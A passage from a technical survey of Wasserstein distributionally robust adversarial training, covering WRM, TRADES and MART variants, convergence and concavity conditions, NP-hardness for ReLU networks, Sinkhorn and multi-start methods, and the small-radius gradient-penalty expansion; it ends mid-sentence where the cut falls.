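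For confidently correct examples, more than one position can satisfy the rule, because it uses the gradient at the destination, which may be steep even if the starting point is flat. With ‖w‖ = 1, a = 0.99 and γ = 0.05, three positions satisfy it, at distances of about 0.11, 4.3 and 9.95 from the original image. The middle one is a local minimum of the loss minus the transport penalty, and the other two are local maxima. The loss minus the penalty is about 0.01 at the near maximum and 0.41 at the far one, so the true maximiser is the far one, which is well across the decision boundary. Gradient ascent from the original image stops at the near one. At γ = 0.125 or above, only one position satisfies the rule.

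### A penalty instead of a limit

PGD training limits each perturbation to a size ε, which is measured in pixel units and stays fixed throughout training. WRM instead uses γ, an amount of loss per unit of squared distance, so its perturbations depend on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss has the same effect on them as halving γ, but doesn't change PGD's perturbations. WRM's perturbations also shrink as the network becomes less sensitive to its inputs, as they did after one update in the two-point example, whereas PGD can continue to use the full ε.

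Some pixel distances are harder to use with a penalty than with a hard limit. Most work on pointwise attacks limits the largest change to any pixel, and PGD enforces this limit easily by clipping. But if the transport cost is the square of that largest change, its gradient is usually zero for all pixels except the one that has changed most. Staib and Jegelka point out that a few ascent steps then change only a few coordinates of the image, far fewer than the true worst case would. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using Euclidean distance in training, even when they later test against attacks that limit the largest pixel change.

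Bai, He and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They accept that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some radius, but note that nothing guarantees it is even near optimal for the intended one. Staib and Jegelka had already observed that there is no closed-form way to choose the multiplier for a desired radius.

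Sinha and colleagues accept this in return for an easier inner maximisation. They argue in part that a network trained with one γ still has a bound on its worst-case loss at every other radius ρ, equal to γρ plus the average surrogate. In the two-point example with γ = 2, the bound at ρ = 1 is 2 + 3.03 = 5.03, and the true worst-case loss is about 4.90. The bound is useful for evaluating a finished network, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained parameters are the best ones for ρ = 1.

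One could also train with several values of γ and keep the network whose achieved radius is closest to the target. This is simple, but it requires a full training run for each value, and the network's parameters may not be optimal for the target radius even if the two radii match.

Staib and Jegelka instead keep the hard constraint and store a separate budget for each training example, initially ε. For each batch, their algorithm pools the examples' budgets, searches for the worst joint perturbation within the pooled budget, and stores the distance each example moved as its new budget. If the points 0.3 and 3 were in the same batch with budgets of 0.711 each, their new budgets would ideally be 0.1 and 1. Because batches are random, budget can gradually spread across the whole dataset while the total stays the same. The procedure needs no multiplier, and its one-step version takes about as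 much computation as the fast gradient sign method. However, training was less stable with small batches, which they attribute to slower redistribution of budgets.

Bai, He and colleagues also set the radius δ explicitly, but use the small-radius rule to divide it among batches. Each batch gets a radius of δ times the ratio of its root mean square gradient length to that of the full training set. For every batch, they re-estimate the full-set value from a random 10% of the training data and smooth the estimates over time. If the network stayed fixed, the attacks on the batches would together form a permissible attack of radius δ on the whole dataset. Because the network changes during training, this is only approximately true. The rule for dividing δ is also an approximation, accurate when δ is small.

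### TRADES, MART and the soft ball

Pointwise adversarial training has several well-known variants, and WRM corresponds only to the basic one. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, extend the Wasserstein formulation to others and let the multiplier adapt during training. Write h(x) for the vector of class probabilities that the network returns, h_y(x) for the probability of the correct label, and CE for cross-entropy. In each objective below, the average runs over the training examples and the maximum over all x′ within ε of x:

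PGD training: E[ CE(h(x), y) + β max CE(h(x′), y) ]

TRADES: E[ CE(h(x), y) + β max KL(h(x′), h(x)) ]

MART: E[ BCE(h(x), y) + β (1 − h_y(x)) max KL(h(x′), h(x)) ]

The constant β sets how much weight robustness gets relative to ordinary accuracy. Unlike the original min-max objective, the version of PGD training here includes a loss on the clean image.

TRADES comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which splits the error rate under attack into the ordinary error rate and a boundary error from correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the decision boundary. The first term of the TRADES loss reduces the ordinary error. The second penalises changes in the prediction near each training input, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The attack used in training searches for the nearby image whose predicted probabilities differ most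 from the original's, without using the label.

MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, multiplies this second term by 1 − h_y(x), so examples count more when the network gives their correct label a low probability. Its term for the clean image, BCE, is −log h_y(x) − log(1 − the highest probability of any wrong label). The original method chooses x′ by maximising cross-entropy, but Bui and colleagues have to use a slightly different maximisation to fit MART into their framework.

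TRADES and MART do not fit the usual Wasserstein problem directly, because they compare a moved image with its original, and a distribution over moved images contains no record of where each one came from. Bui and colleagues solve this by representing each example as a triple (x, x, y). The adversary may move the first copy of the image at the usual cost, but changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost. The duality theorem then gives

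minimise over θ and γ ≥ 0: γε + E[ sup over x′ of ( g(x′, x, y) − γ c(x′, x) ) ]

where g is the expression inside one of the three averages above, evaluated at x′ without the maximum. Bai, Jiang and colleagues reach an equivalent formulation by optimising over couplings, which record both ends of every move.

The distance penalty lets the loss weights affect how far an example moves. With a hard ball, β and MART's factor 1 − h_y(x) only multiply the maximum, so they do not affect which x′ attains it. With the penalty, a larger weight increases the gain in loss from moving an example but leaves the penalty unchanged, so a longer move can be optimal. Other things being equal, the Wasserstein version of MART therefore moves uncertain examples further as well as giving them more weight.

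Bui and colleagues recover the pointwise methods as a special case by setting the cost equal to the distance for moves up to ε and to infinity for longer ones. No permitted move then costs more than ε, so the average cost cannot exceed ε either. The adversary can therefore use the whole ball around every example, and the objective becomes the pointwise one. The result is correct, but the shared budget has no effect in this case, because the infinite cost alone limits the perturbations.

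Their algorithm replaces the infinite cost with a steep one. For a distance d, the cost is d inside the ball and ε + (d − ε)/τ outside it. The smaller the parameter τ, the more the soft ball resembles a hard one. The search starts at a random point near x, since the KL term has zero gradient at x itself. It alternates between a step that raises g and a step back towards x whose size depends on γ, with no projection onto the ball. After each batch, γ changes by

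γ ← γ − η (ε − average cost of the perturbations in the batch)

so it falls when the images have moved too little and rises when they have moved too far. In principle this answers the objection about the radius, because γ adjusts until the average cost matches ε.

Bui and colleagues argue that a fixed γ makes WRM "fundamentally same as PGD", since each search uses information about only one example, while an adaptive γ brings in information about the others. This describes the computation correctly, but it does not mean that WRM's perturbations are uncoordinated. The same penalty γ applies to every example, and by duality, if the searches succeed, the perturbations are exactly those an adversary would choose with a shared budget equal to the achieved radius. Fixing γ does not, however, give control over the size of that budget.

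The adaptive multiplier may also contribute little. Bui and colleagues report in an appendix that the average cost usually stays below ε, so γ falls towards zero and stays there. At γ = 0 the shared budget has no effect, and the algorithm as they describe it has neither a penalty nor a projection to limit the perturbation, so ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel 20/255 from its random starting value. Yet they found that at the end of training on CIFAR-10, every pixel change was within 1.1 times ε = 8/255, with 78% of the changes slightly above ε. These two reports are hard to reconcile unless γ was still large enough to restrain the changes or the code contained another limit. The method improves on its pointwise counterpart, by two to three percentage points for PGD training on CIFAR-10, but the gain may come more from the softer edge of the ball than from moving budget between examples.

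Training on CIFAR-10 also departs from the theory because the step back towards x uses Euclidean distance while the update of γ uses the largest pixel change, so the two updates do not follow the gradient of a single objective. The distributional version of TRADES by Bai, He and colleagues makes a similar compromise. It replaces the W∞ limit with a W2 limit, chooses the perturbations with ReDLR, and updates the parameters with cross-entropy. ReDLR directs the budget to images that can still become misclassified, but it is flat on images that already are, so it would give the network no signal for correcting them. Because the two losses differ, however, the envelope theorem no longer justifies treating the perturbed images as fixed when computing the gradient of a worst-case loss.

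### The two kinds of training in linear regression

For linear regression, one can write down the worst-case loss exactly and compare the whole family from W2 to W∞. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, consider a model that predicts θ·x, with squared error as the loss. Let rᵢ = |θ·xᵢ − yᵢ| be the size of the error on example i, and let ‖θ‖\* be the largest change in the prediction that moving x by one unit can cause. For every p from 2 to ∞, they prove that the worst expected loss over a W_p ball of radius δ is

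sup over t₁, …, tₙ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σ tᵢ^p ≤ δ^p of (1/n) Σ (rᵢ + tᵢ‖θ‖\*)²

This is pointwise adversarial training with a separate budget tᵢ for each example and a limit on the budgets as a group. Below p = 2 the worst loss is infinite for any nonzero θ, because the squared error grows faster than the transport cost. At the two ends of the range the formula simplifies:

p = ∞: (1/n) Σ (rᵢ + δ‖θ‖\*)²

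p = 2: ( √((1/n) Σ rᵢ²) + δ‖θ‖\* )²

The pointwise adversary adds the same amount to every error, while the W2 adversary increases every error by the same percentage. The two-point example is a case of this formula with θ = 1, targets of zero, and half the squared error as the loss. Its root mean square error is 2.132, and ½(2.132 + 0.711)² gives the same 4.04 as before.

If the adversary measures distance by the largest change to any input variable, ‖θ‖\* is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Minimising the p = 2 expression is then the square-root Lasso, a regression method that adds a multiple of this sum to the root mean square error and tends to set unimportant coefficients to zero. Earlier work had established both special cases. Stefansson and colleagues show that several properties of these cases hold for the whole range of p.

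Suppose the targets come from a true linear model with Gaussian noise, the inputs are bounded, and δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Then, with high probability, the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n. It falls as fast as 1/n if, in addition, few of the true coefficients are nonzero, the inputs are not too strongly correlated, and the adversary's distance is measured by the largest change to any variable. The same choice of δ works for every p and can be made without knowing the noise level.

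The two kinds of training differ more at very large and very small radii. When δ is large enough, every coefficient of the best robust model is zero, so its predictions don't depend on the inputs. The smallest δ at which this happens is never larger under W2 than under W∞. For two examples with input 1 and targets 1 and 3, it is about 0.89 for W2 and 1 for W∞.

When there are more coefficients than examples and δ is small enough, the best robust model is the perfect fit to the training data with the smallest ‖θ‖\*. The largest δ for which this holds is the same for all p above 2 and typically higher at p = 2. Judging by the formula, this is because small departures from a perfect fit increase the worst-case loss in proportion to the average size of the errors if p is above 2, and in proportion to their root mean square if p = 2. The root mean square is at least as large as the average, so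 the same errors typically raise the loss more at p = 2. Robust training with a W2 ball therefore moves from a perfect fit to ignoring the inputs over a narrower range of radii than training with p above 2.

Stefansson and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error, so equal rates do not mean that the trained models are equally accurate. The bounds also leave open whether some problems produce large differences between values of p. In linear regression, all examples share the same ‖θ‖\*, so only the size of the error determines how far each one moves. In a neural network, the output's sensitivity to the input also varies from image to image, and the W2 adversary can exploit that variation.

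## Theory of computation: when the worst case can be found

Linear regression has an exact formula for the worst-case loss, but for a neural network WRM has to search for each perturbed example. Gradient ascent is certain to find the worst one only if the penalised loss, ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0), has a single peak. Sinha and colleagues prove that it does when γ is large enough compared with the curvature of the loss (how fast its gradient changes with the input).

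### The condition for a single peak

A loss is smooth in the input if some constant Lzz satisfies

‖∇z ℓ(θ; z) − ∇z ℓ(θ; z′)‖ ≤ Lzz ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of inputs. Lzz then bounds the curvature of the loss in every direction. Subtracting γ times the transport cost bends the loss downwards. Sinha and colleagues assume that the cost has a curvature of at least 1 in every direction, so the penalised loss has a curvature of at most Lzz − γ. If γ is greater than Lzz, this number is negative. The penalised loss is then strongly concave and has only one maximum.

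Squared Euclidean distance has a curvature of 2, so with this cost γ only needs to exceed Lzz/2. In the two-point example, the loss ½(θz)² has Lzz = θ², and the second derivative of the penalised loss is θ² − 2γ. With γ = 2, the penalised loss has a single peak if θ is between −2 and 2. Outside that range, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the surrogate is infinite. Images have bounded pixel values, so their surrogate stays finite, but the penalised loss may have several peaks.

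The linear classifier with two classes has Lzz = ‖w‖²/4, because the curvature of cross-entropy in the score is a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. For ‖w‖ = 1, the threshold is γ = 0.125. In the earlier example, only one position satisfied the rule for the worst-case perturbation from this value upward.

When γ is above the threshold, each step of gradient ascent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the peak. If perturbations are penalized by squared distance and the step size is 1/(2γ + Lzz), the standard analysis shows that each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 2Lzz/(2γ + Lzz). If γ = Lzz, at most 0.2% of the distance remains after 15 steps. If γ = 0.55Lzz, just above the threshold, as much as 48% may remain, so in practice γ needs to exceed the threshold by some margin.

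### What the convergence theorem promises

Write F(θ) for the expected surrogate. For a loss that is not convex in θ, the theorem of Sinha and colleagues requires γ > Lzz and three further smoothness constants. Lθθ and Lθz limit how fast the parameter gradient changes with θ and with z, and Lzθ limits how fast the input gradient changes with θ. The gradients from single examples must have a variance of at most σ², and each inner search must end within ζ of the true maximum value. Let Δ be an upper bound on how far F at the start of training lies above its lowest possible value. With a suitable constant step size, after T updates,

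(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θᵗ)‖² ≤ σ √(8LφΔ/T) + 2Lθz²ζ/(γ − Lzz), where Lφ = Lθθ + LθzLzθ/(γ − Lzz)

The left side is the average squared length of the gradient during training. The first term on the right shrinks as 1/√T, the same rate as for ERM with a smooth non-convex loss. Since the bound is on the squared length, halving the bound on the gradient itself takes 16 times as many updates. The second term does not depend on T, so more training cannot lower it. A more accurate inner search does lower it, and under strong concavity a few more ascent steps reduce ζ quickly.

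Both terms grow without limit as γ approaches Lzz. The two-point example shows why. The second derivative of its surrogate in θ is about 4.1z0² at θ = 1 but about 4,000z0² at θ = 1.9, close to the limit of 2, so a parameter step that is safe at θ = 1 can be far too long at θ = 1.9.

A small gradient means that training has come near a stationary point of F, which could be a poor local minimum or a saddle point rather than a global minimum. The theorem bounds an average over all updates, so the gradient at the final network could be larger than the bound. Sinha and colleagues prove a stronger result at the same rate for losses that are convex in θ, but the losses of deep networks are not.

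The theorem also assumes that one value of Lzz holds for all θ, even though it places no limits on θ. In the two-point example, Lzz is θ², which has no upper bound, and doubling the weights of the linear classifier quadruples its Lzz. The assumption is therefore realistic only if the weights stay within a bounded region. The projection in WRM's parameter update could keep them there, but the theorem covers only the update without projection.

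### ReLU networks

The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has no finite Lzz. It returns max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Suppose the loss is the ReLU itself, with x0 = −0.1 and γ = 2. The penalised loss is 0 at x0 and reaches its maximum of 0.025 at x = 0.15, but gradient ascent never leaves x0 because the slope there is zero. A larger γ does not solve the problem, because gradient ascent then fails in the same way from starting points closer to x = 0.

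The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. Its slope is continuous and its curvature never exceeds 1, so any γ above 0.5 gives a single peak. With γ = 2, the search from −0.1 now reaches 0.15.

Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a whole ReLU network is NP-hard when each input may vary within a fixed interval. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof relies on *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which reduced 3-SAT to a question about ReLU networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A or B or not C". The corresponding question for a network is whether any permitted perturbation raises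 the loss to at least a given value b. Comparing the maximum loss with b answers this question, so computing the maximum is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

ReLUs can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression 1 − ReLU(x_C − x_A − x_B) is then 0 if the example clause is false and 1 if it is true. The network adds up one such expression per clause, plus M|x − ½| for each input, which two ReLUs can compute. If M is large enough, every input is 0 or 1 wherever the sum is at its maximum, and that maximum equals the number of clauses plus M/2 per input only if all the clauses can be true together.

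Sinha and colleagues also cite this result for the penalised search, although their proof is for fixed intervals, as in pointwise training. The construction above also works for the penalised search if every input starts at ½, the network clips its inputs to between 0 and 1, and M is made larger. But NP-hardness concerns the worst networks one could build, and it does not show how often gradient ascent fails on networks trained on real images.

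Sinha and colleagues recommend ELUs or sigmoids in place of ReLUs. This makes Lzz finite for given weights, but not necessarily small. The function ELU(kx)/k differs from a ReLU by at most 1/k, so an ELU network with suitably scaled weights can approximate a ReLU network arbitrarily closely. At a fixed γ, its worst case is then as hard to find as the ReLU network's.

### Costs based on the largest pixel change

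The theorem does not cover a transport cost equal to the square of the largest pixel change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 1 and another by 0.5. Increasing the second change to 0.6 leaves the cost the same, so the penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction. If the loss curves upwards there, the penalised loss does too, however large γ is.

For this cost Sinha and colleagues propose a proximal algorithm, a type of method that handles the smooth and non-smooth parts of an objective in separate steps. It comes without a guarantee of finding the worst case. Each iteration first moves the image by s∇x ℓ, ignoring the cost. It then cuts every pixel change larger than some level β down to β, and leaves smaller changes as they are. If dⱼ is the change in pixel j after the first step, β solves

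Σⱼ max(|dⱼ| − β, 0) = 2γsβ

With 2γs = 1 and changes of 3, 2 and 0.5, β is 5/3, so the new changes are 1.67, 1.67 and 0.5. PGD also clips, but at a fixed ε, whereas β depends on γ and on the current changes. (The paper's closed-form expression for β does not solve this equation in general, though the last line of its proof gives one that does.)

### Do real networks meet the condition?

Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate test for whether the penalised loss is concave. The test computes the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input, at each training example. With squared-distance cost, the penalised loss is concave at that point if the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is below 2γ. They report strong concavity for 98% of the training images on their small MNIST network.

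But the test can miss a second peak further away if the Hessian is computed only at the original image. This happens in the earlier example of a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, a = 0.99 and γ = 0.05, where gradient ascent misses the true maximum. The image passes the test because the curvature there is 0.0099, far below 2γ = 0.1, but the curvature rises to 0.25 at the decision boundary.

The more serious objection is that a γ large enough for deep networks allows only very small perturbations. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the perturbed points then stay so close to the data that training turns back into ERM, and that any useful γ is far below the threshold. The worst-case perturbation has length ‖∇x ℓ‖/(2γ), so above the threshold it is shorter than G/Lzz, where G is the largest norm of the input gradient. This limit is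 not very restrictive for the linear classifier, where the perturbation at the threshold moves an image with a = 0.88 to the decision boundary. In a deep network, Lzz could be much larger relative to G, which would make the permitted perturbations tiny.

It is unclear how large Lzz is. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even the largest slope of a network is NP-hard to compute, and that upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reach the order of 10⁶. They reason that curvature is at least as hard to bound. But these bounds are loose and apply to the first derivative, so they don't show that Lzz is large. Lzz is also a worst case over all inputs, whereas the search only needs concavity in the region it crosses. Given the MNIST figure, their statement that useful values of γ "invariably" break concavity seems too strong for small networks, though it may well be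 right for large ones.

Below the threshold, WRM still runs, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes a heuristic like PGD training, because the inner search may stop at a local maximum below the global one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the effect on training when the loss is convex in θ and has bounded gradients. After H full-gradient updates, the robust loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times 1/√H, plus the average amount by which the inner searches fell short of the maximum. The bound doesn't require the loss to be concave in the input, but it is useful only if some method keeps that shortfall small.

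### Replacing the maximum with an average

One way to avoid a search with many peaks is to make the adversary spread its probability mass. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance,

W_κ(P, Q) = inf over couplings of ( E[c(Z, Z′)] + κH )

where H is the relative entropy of the coupling with respect to a reference measure. It is large when the plan concentrates mass on few destinations. The worst-case distribution then has a density if the reference measure does, instead of consisting of a few points. Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic when the true distribution is continuous.

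For a fixed γ and squared-distance cost, a short calculation shows that the robust surrogate becomes, up to a constant,

γκ log E[ exp( ℓ(θ; (x, y)) / (γκ) ) ]

where x is the original image plus Gaussian noise with variance κ/2 in each pixel. The exponential gives the highest losses most of the weight, and as κ shrinks the expression approaches the ordinary surrogate. For the data point at 3 in the two-point example, the surrogate changes from 6 to 6 + 0.29κ. The perturbed point at 4 becomes a normal distribution around 4 with variance 2κ/3.

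Computing an average doesn't require the loss to be concave in the input, so Wang and colleagues can allow almost any loss and transport cost. But they must estimate the logarithm of an average from samples, which gives biased gradients. Their algorithm balances this bias against the variance, and finds a solution within δ of the optimum using on the order of 1/δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee requires a loss convex in θ, so it doesn't extend to deep networks as it stands. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) adds that the analyses of such methods often assume a bounded loss and yield the worst-case distribution only indirectly. He proposes sampling algorithms that produce the robust parameters and the worst-case distribution together.

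When κ is small, a few rare noise patterns dominate the average, and for images with thousands of pixels, a modest sample will probably contain none of them. Training then comes close to adding random noise, which was a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in the experiments of Szegedy and Goodfellow.

### Keeping the radius fixed as data arrive

WRM fixes γ and does not control the radius ρ. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, keep ρ fixed while examples arrive one at a time. After each new example, an oracle (a subroutine whose accuracy is assumed) returns a nearly worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein ball around all the data so far. The learner takes one gradient step on that distribution and reports the average of its decisions.

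They compare this average with the best decision for a ball around the true distribution. If extreme data values are sufficiently rare, then with high probability the difference in worst-case loss after T examples is at most of order

(log T / T)^min(1/m, 1/(2p))

where m is the number of input variables and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. With one variable and p = 2, the exponent is 1/4. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is 1/784, so halving the bound would take about 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples, even ignoring the logarithm.

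Chen and colleagues tested their method on inventory decisions in which only demand is uncertain. On synthetic data, the average gap to the optimum fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to 0.0000055 after 10,000. Processing the whole stream took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for repeatedly solving the problem from scratch. On daily bicycle rentals from 2012, their method had a higher worst-case expected profit than online ERM (0.309 compared with 0.194) but a slightly lower average profit (0.485 compared with 0.497).

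The oracle is the obstacle for neural networks. Chen and colleagues can supply one because they assume the loss is convex in the decision and is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had already found a convex program under conditions close to these. An oracle for a deep network would have to solve the same non-concave search as before, now with a joint budget.

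### Searching for all the perturbations together

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accept that γ will be below the threshold and try to improve the search. The inner problems for different examples share the same loss and differ only in the point from which the penalty measures distance, so a good position for one example may also work for another.

An optimal set of perturbations is also cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations among the examples can reduce the total squared distance. If one could, the adversary would reach the same destinations with a smaller total. Running gradient ascent separately on each example can violate this condition. In a two-dimensional case with γ = 3, gradient ascent moves the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of 36.6. Exchanging the two destinations lowers it to 28.0.

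Their first method, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient ascent with a reassignment step, in which each example in the batch takes whichever position found so far is best for it. If each ascent runs until it converges, the positions stop changing after finitely many rounds. They also prove that, for any γ > 0 and any data distribution with positive density everywhere, the method comes arbitrarily close to the global maximum with probability tending to 1 as the batch grows. This guarantee is reassuring in two dimensions, but with thousands of pixels the necessary batch could be far too large to use.

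The second method trains another neural network to perturb the images. This network computes a convex function of its input, and the function's gradient at an image is the perturbed image. Gradients of convex functions are always cyclically monotone, so the adversary is too.

They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a collection of diverse attacks, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. They also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, and on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. In the table, "separate ascent" is WRM's inner search with γ too small for a guarantee.

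| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Corruptions (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | not given |
| PGD training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Separate ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00 | 49.61 | 80.20 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
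| Convex-network adversary | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Both new methods beat the other robust ones on every accuracy measure, though ERM was clearly better on the new test images. Sinkhorn training took almost five times as long as separate ascent and gained less than one percentage point of accuracy under attack. Separate ascent took a third as long as the convex-network adversary, although Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the convex-network adversary as faster than every other distributional baseline. They also tested the methods on balancing a pole on a moving cart, with some pole masses, lengths and gravity settings outside the training range. The convex-network adversary kept the pole up longest in every variant, and multi-start ascent came second.

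It is less clear that cyclical monotonicity explains the gains on images. If every perturbation is shorter than half the distance between the two closest images in a batch, reassigning destinations cannot lower the total cost. Different photographs are usually much further apart than the radius of 0.5 used in the test, so reassignment would rarely have anything to correct if the training perturbations were of similar size. Poor assignment added only about 0.0008 to the average squared distance for separate ascent. It added seven times as much for a competing sampling method, which still did better under AutoAttack, at 50.37%. Multi-start ascent also repeats the gradient search over several rounds, so part of its advantage may come from searching longer.

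## Theory of small balls: the gradient penalty

If the Wasserstein ball is small enough, the curvature of the loss hardly matters, and one input gradient per example is enough to approximate the worst expected loss. Write gᵢ = ∇x ℓ(θ; zᵢ) for the input gradient at example i, and G for the root mean square of the gradient lengths. For a W2 ball of radius δ, with Euclidean distance between images,

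worst expected loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + δG + o(δ), where G = √((1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²)

The error term o(δ) becomes negligible compared with δ as δ shrinks. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this formula in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. The formula means that training on a small Wasserstein ball is close to ERM with a penalty on the input gradients.

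### Deriving the expansion

Suppose the adversary moves example i by a short vector uᵢ. The loss on that example rises by about gᵢ·uᵢ, so the adversary wants to

maximise (1/n) Σ gᵢ·uᵢ subject to (1/n) Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ≤ δ²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most δG. The adversary reaches the bound by choosing

uᵢ = δ gᵢ / G

This is the earlier rule for small radii, with each image moving in proportion to its gradient.

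The linear approximation needs justification, because even a small W2 ball allows a little mass to travel far. A fraction ε of the data can move a distance δ/√ε. Bartl and colleagues assume that the gradient is continuous and, for p = 2, grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. A move of length t then raises the loss by at most a constant times (t + t²), so the fraction ε adds at most a constant times (√ε·δ + δ²) to the average. Long moves require a small ε, and both terms are then small compared with δ. The proof itself obtains the upper bound by writing each change in loss as an integral of the gradient along the path of the move, and the lower bound by trying the perturbation above.

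One can also get the penalty from the duality theorem. When γ is large, the perturbations are short, and the robust surrogate is about

max over u of [ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + gᵢ·u − γ‖u‖² ] = ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + ‖gᵢ‖²/(4γ)

So WRM with a large fixed γ is roughly ERM plus 1/(4γ) times the average squared gradient length. Adding the budget term γδ² and minimising over γ gives γ = G/(2δ) and a total penalty of δG, as before. Training is easier with γ fixed than with δ fixed, because a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of an average over examples but not of G, which is the square root of such an average.

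### Other distances, and the fast gradient sign method

For a general norm ‖·‖ between images, the penalty uses the dual norm ‖g‖\*, the largest value of g·u over steps u of length 1. For a W_p ball with p > 1, it also uses the conjugate exponent q = p/(p − 1), which is 2 for p = 2 and 1 for p = ∞. Bai, Jiang and colleagues state the result as

worst expected loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + δG_q + o(δ), where G_q = ((1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖\*^q)^(1/q)

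uᵢ = δ h(gᵢ) (‖gᵢ‖\*/G_q)^(q−1)

Here h(g) is the step of length 1 for which h(g)·g = ‖g‖\*. In the table, ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components.

| Ball | Distance between images | Penalty | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | Euclidean | δ × root mean square of ‖g‖₂ | δ g / G₂ |
| W2 | Largest pixel change | δ × root mean square of ‖g‖₁ | δ sign(g) ‖g‖₁ / G₂ |
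| W∞ | Euclidean | δ × average of ‖g‖₂ | δ g / ‖g‖₂ |
| W∞ | Largest pixel change | δ × average of ‖g‖₁ | δ sign(g) |

The last row is the fast gradient sign method, so this method is also the first-order solution for a whole W∞ ball. Repeating the steps in the other rows and projecting back onto the ball gives multi-step attacks too.

A KL ball leads to a different penalty. Bartl and colleagues cite Lam's (2016) result that a KL ball of radius δ² raises the worst expected loss by about δ√(2 Var ℓ), where Var ℓ is the variance of the loss across examples. The adversary can only reweight examples, so the KL penalty is zero if all the losses are equal, even when the network is extremely sensitive to its inputs.

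### How accurate is it?

In the two-point example with θ = 1, the gradients are 0.3 and 3, so G = 2.132. At δ = 0.711, the expansion gives 2.2725 + 1.515 = 3.7875, while the exact worst-case loss is 4.04. The gap is 0.2525, or ½δ². For the W∞ ball of the same radius, the expansion uses the average gradient, 1.65, instead of G and gives 3.445. The exact value is 3.70, so the gap is again ½δ².

The perturbation is more accurate than the penalty here. Its formula moves the points by 0.1 and 1, the same distances as in the true worst case, and the average loss at the new positions is 4.04. There is no error left because the expansion is used only to choose the perturbation, and the real loss is then evaluated at the perturbed points. This example is unusually favourable because the loss is quadratic. In general, both methods have an error of o(δ).

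The missing ½δ² comes from the curvature of the loss. In *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Sauldubois (2026) proves that the next term of the expansion is half the average of uᵢ·Hᵢuᵢ, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. In the two-point example, the curvature is 1 and the average squared length of uᵢ is δ², so this term is ½δ². The theorem does not formally cover this example because it assumes a distribution without point masses and, for an ordinary expected loss, strong concavity on the data. In the paper's numerical example, which is not a classifier, the linear approximation clearly differs from the true value beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order approximation stays close.

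Bartl and colleagues also show that, under slightly stronger growth conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss at radius δ is the root mean square gradient at the worst-case distribution (or the largest such value, if there are several worst-case distributions). At δ = 0.711 the two points have moved to 0.4 and 4, and the slope has risen from 2.132 to 2.843. The gradient penalty uses the initial slope G at every radius, so it underestimates the worst-case loss whenever the loss gets steeper as the points move.

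### What the penalty does to the trained model

Bartl and colleagues prove that restricting the choice of parameters to ERM solutions changes the lowest achievable worst-case loss by only o(δ). So if ERM has a unique solution, robust training cannot improve on that solution's worst-case loss to first order. If several parameter settings minimise the ordinary loss, robust training favours the one with the smallest G.

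The parameters do move in proportion to δ, however. When the Hessian H of the ordinary training loss in θ is invertible at the ERM solution θ\*, and some further smoothness conditions hold,

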